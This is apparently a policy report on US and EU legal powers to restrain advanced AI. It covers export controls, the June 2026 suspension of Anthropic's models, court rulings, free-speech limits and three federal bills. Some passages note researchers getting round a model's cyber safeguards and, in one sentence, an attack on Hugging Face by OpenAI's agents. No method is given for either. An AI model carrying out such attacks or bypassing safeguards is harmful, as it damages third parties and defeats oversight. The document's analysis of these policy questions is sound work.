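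Part of the idea survives in the revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI and cloud services, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link but not carelessness, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The directive removes the old financial caps and extends the damage covered to medically recognised psychological harm. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update, and a hacker's involvement does not reduce its liability.

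The directive may take time to work as intended. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had passed the necessary national law by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day notes that a substantial update can bring one under the new directive, which could matter a great deal for models that developers change every few weeks.

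The directive remains a law for ordinary accidents. It generally keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could protect a developer whose model fails in a wholly new way. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable. It does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a victim may win against a company that can't pay. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, so Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its losses from an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents.

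## Which legal powers exist and what limits them

A government can use an instrument only if a law authorises it and the courts uphold its use. In the United States, Congress could enact many of the bans, licences, standards and taxes proposed for AI, subject to the Constitution. The president and the agencies usually need authority from an existing statute, and most statutes that might cover AI are much older than the technology. In June 2026 the Trump administration used one of these older statutes to cut off access to a frontier model, which no administration had done before.

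### The order and the letter of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

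The order did not authorise any compulsory licence, but it also did not change any licensing power that officials already had under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the voluntary review.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about this. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

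In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

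The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it, and that this had revealed a few minor weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including one of its own small models and a Chinese one, could reproduce the single working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could repeat its tests, whereas the government's letter gave no details to check. The tests do not show whether a variation on the technique would have worked for more harmful requests.

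White House officials at first told *WIRED* that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass its safeguards. Security experts doubted this was possible, and the government eventually accepted less than a guarantee. On 26 June it let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Public access returned on 1 July.

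Anthropic also had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These terms resemble licence conditions, although Congress had never created a licence for AI models.

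At the end of June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the White House had vetted. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI had not planned this limit and added it at the White House's request. The hardening that Ropes & Gray had warned of took less than a month. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product has good reason to agree to such a request, and when it agrees, a court has no order to review.

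### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which cover information as well as goods. An export can happen without anything crossing a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who reveals controlled technology to a Chinese colleague has exported it to China.

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, while earlier letters typically concerned particular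 buyers. The article urged Commerce to explain publicly what the threat was and whether other companies' models would face the same treatment.

Bloomberg published Commerce's letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to people from every country and did not say which military intelligence use it feared. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

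Even if the models are controlled technology, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible exports that the department might have meant.

| Possible export | Argument for control | Difficulty | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model | Foreign employees who work with the weights |
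| Dangerous answers | The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | The letter names the models and no particular kind of answer | Foreign users who could obtain such answers |
| Any use of the model | Safeguards might fail, or a rival might copy the model's abilities | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of American software | Every foreign user |

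Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical about remote use. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that a merely theoretical chance to obtain technology is not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not its weights or code.

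Commerce could respond that a model's answers should count as releases because a rival could train its own model on a huge number of them, a practice called distillation. But the deemed export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make every answer a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

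Commerce's case was therefore strongest for the weights, which ordinary customers never access, and weakest for the remote access it cut off. An order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend, but Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

### One lawsuit dropped and one decided

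No court ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the order exceeded both the export statute and the emergency powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). After Commerce withdrew the controls, Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The questions about remote access remain open, and a future order could also harm businesses and end before a judge rules on them.

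An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government did produce a judgment. The company had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models because it feared they would be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and the secretary of war responded in February and March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military work.

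On 27 August Judge Rita Lin held these measures unlawful. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no stated basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She wrote that an empty claim of national security was not a "blank check" for retaliation (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). When she ruled, the government was expected to fight the decision, and a narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

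The ruling restricts why officials may use a power, but leaves open what they could do with real evidence of danger. It could still matter to a challenge like Legion's. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities, and that the secretary of war had publicly celebrated the June letter. A company in Anthropic's position could cite such facts as signs of retaliation.

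### Powers that officials already have

A memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveys the other statutes that might help. It was written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force. It concludes that existing powers would not support a full system for tracking and licensing chips, training and release, but that several could support parts of one.

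| Power | Possible use on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, or direct scarce chips to chosen companies | Officials have used it to increase production |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block or set conditions on dealings with foreigners | The emergency must come largely from abroad, and information is exempt |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize certain electronic devices in a war or emergency | Courts might not accept that data centres count |
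| Federal contracts | Require suppliers to follow safety practices | A company can refuse the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices | It works case by case and deals mainly with harm to consumers |
| Review of foreign investment | Block a foreign purchase of an American company | It covers investments and not the release of a model |

Biden's order used the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on large training runs, security and test results. Opponents said a law about production could not support restrictions. The memorandum calls that argument legally dubious, but acknowledges that officials had mostly used the section for one-off industry surveys and that continuous reporting was unusual. Mark and Scher think the risk of losing in court is too high for a government to depend on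 the act. They also observe that a power to collect information would not let anyone stop a release.

Another part of the act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions. But no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even when officials wanted more masks and ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic, they relied on the milder power to put government orders first.

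A less familiar section of the act could matter more for a pause. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. Developers could use it to agree on how fast to scale up their training runs, which they might otherwise be afraid to discuss with competitors, but no company could be forced to join. Congress also has to renew the act periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so a president needs a current authorisation to use any of these powers.

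The International Emergency Economic Powers Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act between 1976 and the time the memorandum was written. A president might use it to require safety tests before an American company sells AI subscriptions abroad. However, the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from the president's powers under the act, and it is unclear whether courts would apply that phrase to model weights or a chatbot's answers.

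Contracts give the government influence over any company that wants its business. Courts generally uphold contract conditions set by a president that relate closely enough to economical and efficient purchasing. The memorandum suggests that such conditions could forbid contractors to release an advanced model without a safety review, or even to deal with companies that ignore the rules. The second condition resembles the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. A published safety rule that applied to every developer would have a much better chance in court than a penalty imposed on one company for its opinions.

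The Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete models they built with illegally collected data. It could argue that releasing a model without reasonable safety work is an unfair practice. This might serve as a stopgap, according to the memorandum, but the agency has little experience with weapons or other threats to national security.

### Controls on chips

Export law has a firmer basis for controlling chips than chatbots, because chips are physical objects that have to be shipped. On 26 August 2022, the US Commerce Department told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. The department issued general rules on advanced chips that October. When it extended those rules to Nvidia's redesigned chips a year later, it skipped the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect.

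The controls left a gap, because a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the requirement applies to the chips, the Commerce Department has less need to argue that remote use is an export.

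Whether such controls slow China is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls pushed Chinese laboratories to build cheaper, open models and that the gap with American models narrowed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But customers choose models partly on price, so these figures are weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories could have built with unlimited chips. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to chips abroad.

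Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about the June order. The day after Fable 5 became unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and advertised access without borders. A foreign business that depends on an American model now has to consider that it could lose access overnight.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it is published. A ban on AI models, or a licensing requirement for them, could be a prior restraint if courts regard the models or the code behind them as speech.

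The best-known case began in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. American export law classed such programs with weapons and required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that source code, the version people write and read, was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel took no position on object code, the version computers run. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although a second federal appeals court also held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected.

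Mark and Scher conclude from this history that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, but nobody communicates by exchanging the trillions of numbers that make up the weights, which instruct a machine much as object code does. The comparison with object code gives their view about weights some support, but less than they suggest, because the Bernstein panel did not decide whether object code is protected.

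A model also differs from most machines because it is built to produce language. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda, whoever produced it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person makes with a model as that person's speech. A rule that keeps a model from the public could then burden its users' speech rights even if the weights are not protected speech.

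Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws on the Bernstein and Junger cases in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) to suggest that a compulsory pause on AI might violate the First Amendment. Rinehart also quotes the scholar John Villasenor, who sees a "good (though untested) argument" for a constitutional right to train a model on lawfully collected data. Rinehart adds that no clear provision of the Defense Production Act or the president's emergency powers would support a pause, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

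The point about presidential power is stronger than the one about the Constitution. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish programs they had written. A pause would stop companies from running programs on many thousands of chips, which looks more like operating a factory than publishing. Judges have often let the government regulate what software does. Mark and Scher cite decisions that upheld a registration requirement for sellers of a trading program, a prosecution for exporting nuclear simulation software, and limits on code for making untraceable guns.

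A court would apply strict scrutiny to a rule that concerns what a model says, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Strict scrutiny might apply to a test that fails a model for explaining how to make a biological weapon. A rule that does not depend on content, which might include a limit on training compute, would face an easier standard and need only be substantially related to an important interest.

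A law can survive strict scrutiny, but it is difficult. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the government could use that case to defend limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They are less sure that it would persuade a judge who finds the risk of losing control over AI too speculative.

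A licensing system that affects speech usually needs clear criteria, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. The June letter had no published criteria, but Congress could write all four requirements into a statute.

### Clear authority and slow rules

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to shift electricity generation away from coal, using its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the electricity market. In 2024, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes.

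The major questions doctrine would almost certainly apply to a general licence for frontier AI, and Mark and Scher find no agency with the power to create one. Congress would have to make clear that the agency may, for example, restrict the release of model weights, though it would not have to list every measure. The doctrine could also be an obstacle if the Commerce Department tried to use export letters to create a permanent licensing system, although judges tend to give the executive more discretion in foreign affairs.

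Even an agency with clear authority makes rules slowly. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 70% over those 240 days. Asking ten or more companies the same questions requires a separate process, which can take 208 days before a final review of up to 60 more.

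Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", and according to a 2012 government audit they issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. Courts do not always accept an agency's use of this exception. In 2022 a federal judge struck down the requirement to wear masks on public transport, partly because health officials had used the exception improperly. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these rulemaking steps.

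That would save months, but an agency would still need good evidence. Courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary or capricious", for instance when officials ignored an important part of the problem or cannot explain their choice. Lin calls the government's record against Anthropic "slim" on the first page of the judgment. Officials can use public comments to find gaps in their record before a court reviews it.

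### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking away property without due process, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the burden of further safeguards. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault.

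An AI developer that already holds a licence could demand similar treatment. A developer still waiting for its first approval would have a weaker claim, because due process protects what a person is already entitled to. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that licences should expire unless the holder renews them. They add that a government that blocks a finished model might owe its developer compensation.

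In an emergency, officials may act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize food it believed was spoiled, since the owner could sue afterwards if the food was sound. The same reasoning could justify suspending a model that attackers are using. It would give less support to a long suspension with no hearing at any stage.

Singling out one company can be unlawful too. In a case from 2000, an Illinois village would not connect a homeowner to the water supply without a 33-foot strip of her land, although it asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue because she claimed the difference was irrational. Mark and Scher think AI developers would rarely win on this ground if regulators recorded their reasons for treating one company differently.

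### Secret research

Licensing AI models would not stop researchers from publishing a better training method. The main precedent for keeping research secret comes from nuclear physics, where scientists began the practice themselves. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld several papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One contained measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made faulty measurements of graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

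The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy compulsory for information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private or university researcher who has never worked for the government. A 1954 revision gave industry access to some of the information for civilian nuclear power. Officials can also declassify material once its release would pose no undue risk.

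Congress could pass a similar law for AI that covers, for example, methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. No agency has that power today. The law would face a more serious free speech problem than a licence for models would, because algorithms are the part of AI that Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects.

The government must meet an extremely demanding standard to stop a publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Only one court has directly considered born secrets. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government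 dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

The case for secrecy was also stronger for the bomb than it is for AI. Judges had seen what nuclear weapons do, while the catastrophes people fear from AI have not happened. Someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone who learns a better training method can rent chips. Controls on AI would therefore have to rely more on secrecy, which would probably be less effective than it was for the bomb. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence could reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans on research and would restrict only findings that pose a direct and immediate threat.

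### The European contrast

The European Union can restrain a frontier model under the AI Act, a statute written for that purpose, though Graylin and Rosenwasser describe its rules on models with systemic risk as still phasing in. Before fining a developer, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. European law protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but judges generally ask whether a restriction is proportionate and do not start from the strong American presumption against prior restraints.

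The EU can act only where its member states have given it power by treaty. National security remains the member states' responsibility, and the AI Act excludes it. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a model that endangers the public, but it could not have acted to protect military secrets by banning foreigners from using a model. It also cannot make an American company keep a model running. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

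## A map of the options for restraining advanced AI

A government that wants to restrain advanced AI has to choose an instrument and the point at which to apply it. A law against training a superintelligence and a law against offering AI companions to children are both bans, but the officials who enforce them need different evidence from different places. The table below combines the two choices and includes laws in force, bills and other proposals. A dash marks a combination with no prominent example.

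| Point of restraint | Ban | Licence | Standard | Disclosure | Liability | Tax or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | MIRI's draft treaty, for some work on algorithms | – | California's planned Frontier AI Safety Act, a minimum share of research on safety | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | – | – |
| Chips and data centres | Sanders's moratorium on new data centres | November 2026 rule on chips that serve Chinese companies | Chip Security Act, location checks on exported chips | Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | – | No Harm Data Centers Act |
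| Training | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft treaty, for runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | SAFE AI Act draft, limits on capability growth | Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | Weil's strict liability for frontier training | – |
| Internal use | Amodei's proposed wait before a model helps build its successor | Development licence proposed by Anderljung and colleagues | SAFE AI Act draft, tests before internal use | FRONTIER Act, reports of catastrophic risk | SAFE AI Act draft, harm to third parties | – |
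| Release of weights | – | MONITOR Act, approval before release | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | – | – |
| Public access | FRONTIER Act, emergency suspension | MONITOR Act, approval before release | AI Kill Switch Act | California's SB 53, report at release | EU product liability directive | – |
| Particular uses | GUARD Act, AI companions for minors | FDA approval of medical devices that contain AI | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Colorado's 2026 AI law, based on notices | California's bar on blaming an autonomous AI | Sanders's "robot tax" on firms that replace workers |

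KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that a recent bill from State Senator Josh Becker would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the figure and have outsiders verify it. Another recent bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

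The two data centre bills address the burdens that data centres place on the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one would make data centres disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would limit tax benefits to those that meet efficiency standards. The other would make them pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need.

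Even a ban on one use of AI can affect every user. To keep children away from AI companions, the GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to freeze every account until its user proved their age, for example with an identity document or biometric data, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026).

### Why some combinations are missing

The tax column is nearly empty because nobody can say how much one more training run raises the risk of a catastrophe, whereas a power company can easily bill a data centre for electricity. Many American states also offer tax breaks to compete for data centres.

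The map omits liability for research and chips because a court needs a victim and a cause, and many other people's decisions come between an algorithm or a chip and any injury. Published weights raise a similar difficulty, since the person who misuses a model may have modified it first. The EU directive also exempts free software supplied outside a business.

Requiring a licence for research would raise the same free speech and detection problems as other controls on algorithms. A ban on publishing model weights has attracted less support than one might expect, perhaps because people who want to forbid dangerous models would rather stop them from being trained.

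Some proposals do not fit the table. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that a proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal would force companies to choose between owning AI infrastructure and owning AI systems. Amazon, for example, would have to sell either its cloud business or its AI systems. A cloud company with no models of its own might be more willing to report a customer that broke the rules on training, though it would still not want to lose the customer.

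### Six tests for comparing the options

Lawmakers can compare these options by asking whether officials would detect a breach, how soon the rule could take effect, how well it would work as the technology changes, how likely courts would be to uphold it, whether the activity would move abroad, and how much harm a mistake would do. The entries below are rough judgements based on the evidence about each instrument.

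| Option | Detecting a breach | Start | Technical change | Courts | Moving abroad | Cost if mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Easy | Soon after a vote | Poor, as existing chips do more each year | Mostly familiar land-use law | Likely, or to the next county | Lost local revenue, dearer computing |
| Licences for chip exports | Fairly easy, except for smuggling | Days | Needs frequent updates | Firm basis for physical goods | Foreign chipmakers may fill the gap | Lost sales and a stronger foreign chip industry |
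| Limits on capability growth | Hard without good measures | 18 months in the SAFE AI Act draft | Good if the measures keep up | Untested | Possible | Delay to useful models |
| Evaluators inside companies | Good while they have full access | 18 months in the same draft | Good | Untested for AI, but nuclear plants have resident inspectors | Possible | Staff time and leaked secrets |
| Approval before release | Easy for a public product | When an agency has enough staff | Depends on the tests | Open to free speech challenges | Hard to escape if the rule covers foreign sellers | Delay to useful models |
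| Reports and audits | Hard if a company lies | Months | Good | Fairly safe | Unlikely | Small |
| Liability | Only after harm | At once for new injuries | Good | Familiar | Unlikely for products sold locally | Too much caution |

Rules that are easy to enforce often regulate things only indirectly connected to the danger. For example, the construction of a data centre is easy to see, but the building's size does not show whether the chips inside will train a frontier model or stream films. An evaluator working inside a laboratory can see a dangerous experiment, but only if the company gives honest access.

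Regulatory speed matters more for AI than for most technologies. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and a rule takes effect 18 months after the law passes, a developer will by then need only about a fifteenth as much compute to reach a given capability. A compute threshold that Congress chose when it passed the law would be badly out of date on the rule's first day.

A definition based on danger would last longer than one based on training compute. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs very well, or that someone could modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This would cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill keeps the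 10^26 threshold and makes it hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, Biometric Update notes.

Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving abroad depends on which activity the rule covers. A limit on training in the United States does not bind a laboratory in Singapore. A rule on selling to Americans would bind any company that sells to them, so an American company could not avoid it by training abroad.

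### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals under consideration on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the requirements in that version. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deployed the model, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation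 to assess them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model, including one the company used only internally. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether the bill did enough to set up the office that would carry out these provisions.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over risk reports, audits and incidents. The revision would let a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, which is difficult when, for example, one state has faster reporting and another has better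 audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors with few people taking part) and let auditors examine it. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff argues that voluntary promises fail because a company that slows down for safety falls behind those that do not. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he blames this collective action problem and "too much profit motive".

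Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which covers more of the options. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

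The draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, such as compute. It could also set a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to check than one on capabilities, because officials would first need a reliable way to measure capabilities. Without one, a company might meet a capability limit by choosing a test on which its model had improved slowly.

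| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Disclosure and audits | Licence | Standards, with liability |
| Who evaluates models | Private organisations with a federal licence | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside companies |
| Condition for release | None in ordinary cases | Approval | Meeting federal standards |
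| Rule on AI that does AI research | Disclosure and audits | No direct limit on pace | Limits on growth and minimum human oversight |
| Status in early December 2026 | Summary published, July version in committee | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors are still asking for comments. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

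None of the three is law. The two introduced bills will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, a month after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. President Trump has also resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

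### Kill switches and local votes

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The emergency powers in the larger bills depend on this capability, because an order to stop a model achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. Anthropic switched off its models within hours in June 2026, but a shutdown might be harder once a hospital or power station depends on the model. A developer also cannot switch off copies running on published or stolen weights. The bill had not become law by early December either.

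Voters have moved faster than Congress, passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures belong beside Sanders's proposed moratorium on the map, although a restriction need not be a ban. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills and the environment, and limits on buildings usually apply equally to a company training a frontier model and one storing photographs. A developer can also build in another state.

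If enough places refused, computing would become more expensive and large training runs might slow down. But even a nationwide freeze on construction would leave the existing chips running. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, those chips could do a year from now what would take six times as many chips today.

### A model that builds its successor

Suppose a company trains a model, keeps it private, and uses thousands of copies to write code, design experiments and improve the training of the next model. The company exceeds every compute and revenue threshold, but the model has not yet harmed anyone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already uses its models this way to a limited extent, though a person still takes part in building each new model.

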